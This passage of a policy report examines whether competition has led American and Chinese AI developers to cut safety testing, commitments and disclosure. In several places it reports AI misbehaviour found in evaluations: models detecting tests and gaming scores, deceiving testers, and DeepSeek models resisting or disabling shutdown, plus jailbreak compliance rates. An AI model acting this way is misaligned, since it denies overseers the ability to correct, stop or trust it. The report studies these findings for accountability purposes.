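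When winning the race is very valuable, a deal is possible only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind can't put enough pressure on the leader to get a deal. Stafford and Trager also find that such deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

However, sharing research with some rivals could increase the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could bring the technology into use sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap instead raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies.

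Stafford and Trager cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty is not the only reason, since some of the countries without nuclear weapons also rely on an ally's. Critics worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

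That worry is more serious for AI. Under Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader must share some technology without helping the laggard build the technology that the laggard has given up. But, as Bostrom noted, basic AI research usually produces methods that people can use for almost anything. A better way of training a model to write software may also make it better at finding flaws to attack. The United States and China are also doing nearly the opposite of what the deal requires, because the side that is behind publishes more of its methods and neither side gets a promise of restraint in return.

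### Sharing safety methods

The case for sharing is strongest for safety methods, because they can reduce how much precautions slow everyone down without narrowing the leader's margin. In Armstrong's model, a shared method that halved this slowdown could let the leader double its safety level, as could customers' preference for safe products.

Developers may use some of the extra safety to go faster. Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive, which is one possible result of sharing methods, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their original pace. But they would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66% and undo about a quarter of the improvement. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the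 race as fast as before.

Sharing can also add to the free-riding on safety research that Trout described. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect in a version of their model where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then takes fewer precautions, since some of the benefit goes to its rival. This version may fit AI better than the original, because companies that are behind also release models that could cause harm.

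How much a developer gives away by sharing research depends on what it shares. A company worried about its competitors has more reason to keep quiet about safeguards it builds into training than about incident reports or tests for dangerous knowledge. However, a detailed test could help someone misuse a model.

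## Have American developers cut safety work because of competition?

Four American developers have weakened promises to stop if their models become too dangerous, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have said that their actions will depend partly on their rivals. OpenAI has also given its safety testers less time. But nobody outside the companies knows whether safety gets a smaller share of their money, staff or computing power than it used to. Some of the companies also test and report much more now than they did in 2023.

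### How much do developers spend on safety?

No American frontier developer regularly publishes the share of its budget, staff or computing power that goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its survey for the index asked how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey without giving a number, and xAI didn't return it.

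Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that departures had reduced the group to about 16. This is one former employee's count at one company, and OpenAI may have rebuilt the group since. In 2026 it listed eight safety teams and projects for the institute, on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and models that scheme against their developers.

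Most of the available figures on safety spending are for grants to outsiders. A Google DeepMind fund gives $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to a British government fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has committed $25 billion to medical research and "AI resilience", which includes safety research, but the commitment doesn't specify how much is for safety research. None of these figures shows what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

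Published papers are the best measure of safety work that covers several developers over several years. The institute counts research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out system cards and capabilities research.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
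| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 |

The total number of safety papers rose between 2023 and 2024 and hasn't fallen since. If the pace of the first five months of 2026 continued, the year would end with about 55. But the companies have grown too. OpenAI published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2024 although it had hired many more people, so the number of safety papers per employee fell.

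The count has other weaknesses. An independent researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff extended it, so the later figures may reflect slightly different standards. Because it counts papers, it could also miss much of what appears on the blog for unfinished alignment research that OpenAI started in December 2025.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022. That figure mostly describes universities and ends before the release of ChatGPT. There is no reliable data on how the share of resources any American developer devotes to safety has changed over time, so the case that competition has reduced it has to rest on particular decisions by developers.

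### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years.

The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by that date. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total by mid-2026.

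OpenAI didn't keep even this promise, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* OpenAI dissolved the team at about the same time and moved its remaining members to other groups.

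The team had fewer chips than OpenAI had promised, but it may still have had more than OpenAI's alignment researchers had before 2023, so the shortfall wasn't clearly a cut. Competition may not have been the cause either. Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products and did not name a rival. ChatGPT was popular enough that OpenAI would have wanted chips for its customers even without competitors.

### Less time for testing

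The most specific claim that a rival caused a developer to rush its testing is about GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a week to meet the launch date. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough time to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

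The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, cutting months of planned testing to a week. If a court confirms this, it will be strong evidence that commercial rivalry reduced safety work, but so far it is only one side's account.

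In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said testers had six months with that model and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. The Financial Times attributed the change to pressure to keep up with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

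OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This could be true, since a computer can put thousands of questions about weapons to a model overnight, and GPT-4's testers were still working out many of their methods. But some tests can't be hurried. An uplift trial, which checks whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it, takes weeks of volunteers' time. The institute's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model under review.

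Testing has also become harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), models now more often detect tests and find loopholes in them, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability. A week of testing may therefore have been less informative in 2025 than in 2022.

OpenAI's answers to the 2026 survey suggest that outside testers still get less time than they did for GPT-4. The longest continuous access any outside tester had to OpenAI's flagship model before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also completed outside tests only after many of its own teams had started using the model, which was too late to prevent harm from early internal use.

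### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. The early versions included promises to stop. The table compares four of these promises with later versions, using the wording that the Future of Life Institute collected.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
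|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if its safety measures fall behind its models (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | No promise to pause (since 2025) |
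| Meta | Stop development at its "critical" risk level (2025) | Continue development with safeguards (2026) |

OpenAI added its clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times' report. It said that before lowering its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches its highest risk level, "critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards.

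The clause is based on the idea that a second dangerous model adds less risk when a similar one is already available. If criminals can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a strict refusal by another company's model protects fewer people. Each decision made this way is reasonable on its own because it adds only a little risk, but a series of them could become a race to the bottom that leaves everyone worse off. For example, one company might release a model with weak safeguards, a second might weaken its own slightly because the danger already exists, and a third could then point to both.

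The clause allows OpenAI to do less safety work but isn't evidence that it has. It does show that OpenAI treats its rivals' behaviour as a reason to change its own standards, which companies rarely say in documents about themselves.

Anthropic's change went further. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause whenever it couldn't make a model safe enough under its own rules, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by only one company could be counterproductive. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to promise to stop unilaterally while competitors were advancing quickly.

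This argument is similar to the race models, in which a careful developer that stops can lose to a careless one. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, a pause could make AI more dangerous overall, but any developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. The new condition also removes Anthropic's promise to delay when its lead is small, which is when Armstrong and colleagues found races to be most dangerous.

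The new policy does add some safeguards. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, and it requires an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. It also aims to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. In effect, Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with promises to report and monitor. The institute's reviewers thought this was a bad trade, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

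Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to pause development or release in stages. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" pause, in early 2025 it wrote that its response "may" include a pause, and since September 2025 it has made no such promise. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its second-highest risk level. Neither company cites competition as the reason in the passages the institute quotes.

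These changes weakened promises about the future. Nobody has shown that any of the four companies reached the point at which its old promise would have required a pause and then carried on anyway. But dropping a promise before that point does a company less harm than breaking it, so a company that expected to get there soon would have had a reason to change the wording early.

### Late reports from Google and xAI

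Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. The previous year, it had signed international commitments in Seoul that called for openness about testing. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics complained contained few details about safety, and added more over the following weeks.

Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. But anyone could use the model, so labeling it "experimental" did little to reduce the risk. Google did not cite competition, but outsiders did, including Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, who saw the sparse model card as part of a race to the bottom. Google was releasing models faster than before, but a late report doesn't prove that the testing was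 late or incomplete.

Google's reporting is still imperfect. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. Anthropic and Meta each said they had released the version they tested.

xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly for releasing a frontier model without documentation. They worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, so in this case too the clearest failure was in publication.

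xAI gave no competitive reason for the delay. Its safety work may simply have been small from the start, since the company was founded only in 2023. The institute's reviewers found no evidence in 2026 of a meaningful safety team at xAI and noted that no procedure connected its danger thresholds to decisions about release. If xAI never had much safety work, competition can't have reduced it, though the need to catch up could explain why xAI didn't build more.

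### What Coxon and Benton alleged

Two researchers left Anthropic in late summer 2026 and blamed competition more directly. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not claim that it was fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

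Joe Benton, who was about to join METR, published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving the team. He wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because they would lose too much by falling behind. He cited recent cases of AI agents attacking or deceiving outsiders, including the attack on Hugging Face, and attributed Anthropic's better record partly to luck.

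Both men had worked at the companies, and NDTV reported that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had managed Benton, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though a senior employee has little to gain from saying this about the company.

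Their statements are still limited evidence. Neither Coxon nor Benton gave figures or described a safety project that Anthropic had cancelled. Underinvestment, in Benton's sense, means spending less than the danger calls for. A company could double its safety budget and still underinvest if the danger from its models grew faster. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more worried than those who stay, although Hubinger's reply shows that some who stay are worried too.

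Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had already complained of such pressure. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he did not say that it came from competitors.

### Are the rivals companies or countries?

The table puts the same three questions to each case.

| Case | Was safety work reduced? | Was competition the stated reason? | Who was the rival? |
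|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% promise | Less than promised; total unknown | No | None named |
| OpenAI's testing, 2024 and 2025 | Less time; amount of testing unclear | Not by OpenAI, but in press reports and a lawsuit | Companies |
| OpenAI's framework | Standards may now fall | Yes | Any frontier developer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late report; effect on testing unknown | No | None named |
| Grok 4 | Late report; effect on testing unknown | No | None named |
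| Anthropic's policy | Promise to pause weakened | Yes | Other developers, in any country |
| Coxon's and Benton's statements | Alleged to be too little | Yes | Mainly companies |

When anyone named a rival, it was usually another American company, but the clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents apply to American and Chinese developers alike. A Chinese company could therefore trigger OpenAI's clause by publishing the weights of a high-risk model, because users could remove its safeguards. Rivalry between American companies would then be hard to separate from rivalry with China.

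Developers have cited rivalry between countries more openly when changing their rules on military use. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. These bans limited what customers could do with a model, so lifting them didn't reduce testing or research, but they were still safety commitments of a kind.

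### Where developers have done more

Competition has not stopped developers from adding safeguards or delaying products. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies had commercial reasons to avoid an accident, but they could have interpreted the uncertain results in their own favour and did not. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year.

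System cards have also become much more detailed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was about 120 pages long, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had more than 240. Length is a crude measure, since a developer can fill pages with tests that its model passes easily, but the longer cards also contain results that embarrass the company, such as cases in which a model deceived its testers. Part of the change is due to new laws in American states and the European Union, which have begun to require some of this reporting.

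Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best example of a developer holding back a product. Anthropic found that the model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 per attempt. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that in early April 2026 the company gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could repair their software first. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public.

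Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, though the delay probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a company that was behind. The institute judged Mythos to be the strongest model at the time, and scarcity may have added to its reputation. This roughly fits Armstrong's model, in which a leader has room to take precautions if its lead is large enough. It's less clear what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had been about to release an equally capable model to everyone.

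Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models and insisted on limits for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is evidence that at least one developer will accept a commercial loss to keep a rule, even when its own government is the customer.

OpenAI delayed a share sale, and Altman linked the delay to safety work. OpenAI may have put off raising money mainly to be more careful, but companies delay share sales for many reasons. A delay also doesn't by itself give safety researchers more staff or chips.

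### What independent ratings show

In the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They use 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, most of it public, along with the survey answers. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert grades every area. The institute averages the grades and converts them to a scale on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table compares the latest scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

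| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |

Four of the five scores rose slightly in a year when the same companies weakened their promises to pause. In the reviewers' grades, better testing and reporting seem to have offset the weaker promises. Only xAI's score fell, by almost half. All the companies still did badly on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and where the best grade was a D+.

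Small differences between the two years mean little because the indicators and the panel changed. The reviewers also can't tell a company that does little safety work from one that keeps its work private, or check what companies claim. The institute also uses the index for advocacy. It created the index to put reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profits ahead of safety, and two of the indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the method doesn't suit companies that release open models.

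A newer rating, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, puts the models themselves through 17 tests of behavior and is run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, two of Google's newer models came first on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest in rating OpenAI's models.

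Companies that compete for the same customers got very different results, so competition alone can't determine the level of safety. But both tests concern faults that customers would notice, so they provide little evidence about whether developers prepare for rare catastrophes.

Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed AI risks more broadly, worry about competition and warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, governments nominated many of its advisers, and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on drafts. The report summarises existing research and identifies a pressure on developers, but it doesn't measure how much safety work that pressure has prevented.

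For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their estimate fell below 10% for a scenario in which governments and companies took practical precautions. The definition combines commercial and state rivalry, so the study did not measure which worried the experts more. Averaged opinions about the future are also not evidence that a developer has already cut its safety work.

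The institute's index suggests that developers who are behind may be the most likely to cut safety work because of competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest American models and the highest safety scores, while Meta and xAI were behind on both. Similarly, in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But the leaders may score higher because they have more money for safety work, or because stronger models need more testing. Meta also doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because its safety score rose while it was still trying to catch up.

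## How much safety testing do Chinese developers do and publish?

Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of their models. They run more tests than they publish, but outsiders can't tell how many more or how thorough the tests are. In autumn 2026, several of the largest companies began to disclose more.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had a result by launch, according to the Reuters account in The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with statements too vague to count.

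SemiAnalysis counted a safety result only if the developer reported a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Saying that it had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe was not enough. SemiAnalysis looked for results in model cards, release notes and technical reports. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to smaller or later versions.

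That last rule probably lowers the percentage a lot. A company that tests its flagship thoroughly and then releases nine smaller versions would score 10%. Companies also name and count versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by these percentages. However versions are counted, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of the dangers that worry safety researchers most: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the AI.

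SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so its review can't show how much of the lack of reporting is specific to China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports for some major launches, but they also release small models and minor updates, and nobody has counted those in the same way. The American percentage could be far higher than 3.6% and still be low. The Future of Life Institute graded both countries' companies in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above the next tier, which contained xAI and Meta as well as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

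### Tests that the public doesn't see

A developer may have run a safety test even if it published no result. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but it does not say which releases these tests covered.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. It also found serious risks, but it anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A customer choosing between the models would therefore learn little from them.

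Chinese companies may stay silent partly because they have more to lose by admitting risks. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in 2025 that they tend not to publicise risks because they have trouble with Chinese regulators and investors when a model looks risky. If that is the reason, they would stay silent even without foreign rivals.

Chinese developers' silence about safety testing can still make the rivalry worse. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it said nothing about pre-release safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that nobody outside the company could know whether it had run any tests. He argued that this silence strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners and for Washington to restrict chip exports. A developer that tests carefully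 but doesn't disclose it would have the same effect on its rivals as one that doesn't test.

### What Chinese rules require

Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public have to register it. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the government's lists cover new public-facing models and the algorithmic services built on them, and include companies that only deploy someone else's model. Webster writes that the rules for these services are unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring.

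A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adds technical requirements. For example, developers should keep personal information and copyrighted works out of their training data unless they have permission. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubted that officials could enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and the speed at which they release models. They were predicting that commercial rivalry would weaken safety rules, but did not document a case of it.

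SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require a frontier developer to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities, or to publish the assessment. A company could apparently meet its legal duties without checking whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The government's guidance covers much more. On 14 September 2026 the standards committee TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether it will develop beyond their ability to predict or control it. The risks listed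 in the framework include models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or gain access to systems without permission.

The list also contains risks that few American safety researchers would include. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, points to threats to the state's ideology and the disruption of supply chains by other countries' export controls. American chip policy therefore appears in China's official guidance as an AI safety risk. In a single paragraph, TC260 also calls innovation the top priority and risk prevention the starting point, without explaining which should prevail if they conflict.

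Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said it is guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company (interview published by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

China is preparing some firmer rules. In a May 2026 policy, the government told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They have also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

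### British and American tests of Kimi K3

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. As of June 2025, it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up for testing (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

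The British and American institutes published an early assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before anyone could download the weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

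The second test was a simulated break-in at a company with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven out of ten.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in that it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few tests, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the V8 test alone.

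K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the comparison doesn't show whether those safeguards would have worked better. For an open-weight model, safeguards matter less than how much the model knows about hacking, and Moonshot changed this in its next model.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

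As well as filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's practice tasks. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the company's own hacking test, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so Moonshot had slowed the growth in hacking ability but not reversed it. The company said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like OpenAI's clause about high-risk models, this limit depends on what rivals release, so Moonshot can publish a model that is better at hacking each time an American developer does.

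Moonshot announced the change eight days after China published its draft export controls. That is too little time to filter the data and train a model, so the published draft can't have been the cause. But Moonshot may have known that controls were coming, because officials had been discussing limits with other developers since July.

Tencent disclosed more. For cybersecurity, it trained its Hy4 model only on defensive material, such as how to find and fix flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools or breaking into systems. According to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company said when it launched the model on 4 November that its own tests had found no sign of increased hacking risk and no meaningful help with harmful biology. It promised to publish a fuller report when it released the weights.

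The result was an 81-page system card with outside evaluations of severe risks. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), this was a first for a major Chinese AI company. The card came out after Hy4 was already available to customers. But a developer can't take back an open-weight model's weights once they are released, so a report that comes out by then is still useful.

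DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess V4 Pro for five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers but sometimes resisted being shut down. The August version was substantially safer than the April one. DeepSeek agreed not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. That agreement makes the assessment more credible, but Concordia compared versions DeepSeek had already released, so its findings could not have delayed either release.

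Other companies took smaller steps. Zhipu carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

It is hard to say what prompted this. Officials were paying more attention to loss of control, and the new framework and the draft export controls appeared that autumn. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that Chinese developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Foreign businesses may want to see test results before they buy. If customers were the reason, competition would have led developers to do somewhat more on safety.

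### Are Chinese developers careless, or does the state keep their models safe?

The recent disclosures and earlier research are evidence that some Chinese developers care about safety, which American opponents of slowing AI development sometimes deny. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory warned in 2025 that DeepSeek's models might copy themselves to other machines without human supervision, and its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a chapter on self-replication. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, visitors to several Chinese companies met a researcher who trained AI agents and took some cues on safety from Western organisations such as METR, so safety methods published by Western groups do reach some Chinese developers.

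However, much of this research comes from laboratories and consultancies that don't release frontier models. Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent the problem is. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

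A US government evaluation in 2025 casts doubt on the claim that strict state control makes Chinese models safe. With publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. DeepSeek's V3.1 was also more likely to repeat misleading Chinese government positions, doing so in 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. Training a model to follow the party line evidently does not ensure that it refuses harmful requests.

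The American government had an interest in this result, and the Commerce Secretary used it to warn against foreign AI. The evaluators also ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, without any filters the company might add to its service. But researchers at the China Media Project got similar results on DeepSeek's own website. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how they easily obtained instructions for making explosives, fentanyl and anthrax, and how an equally simple trick worked on an Alibaba model.

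DeepSeek's models have improved since then. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without money or special access from DeepSeek. It found the model safer than earlier versions and close to the leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported Fangcun's caution that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

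## What safety information do rival companies share?

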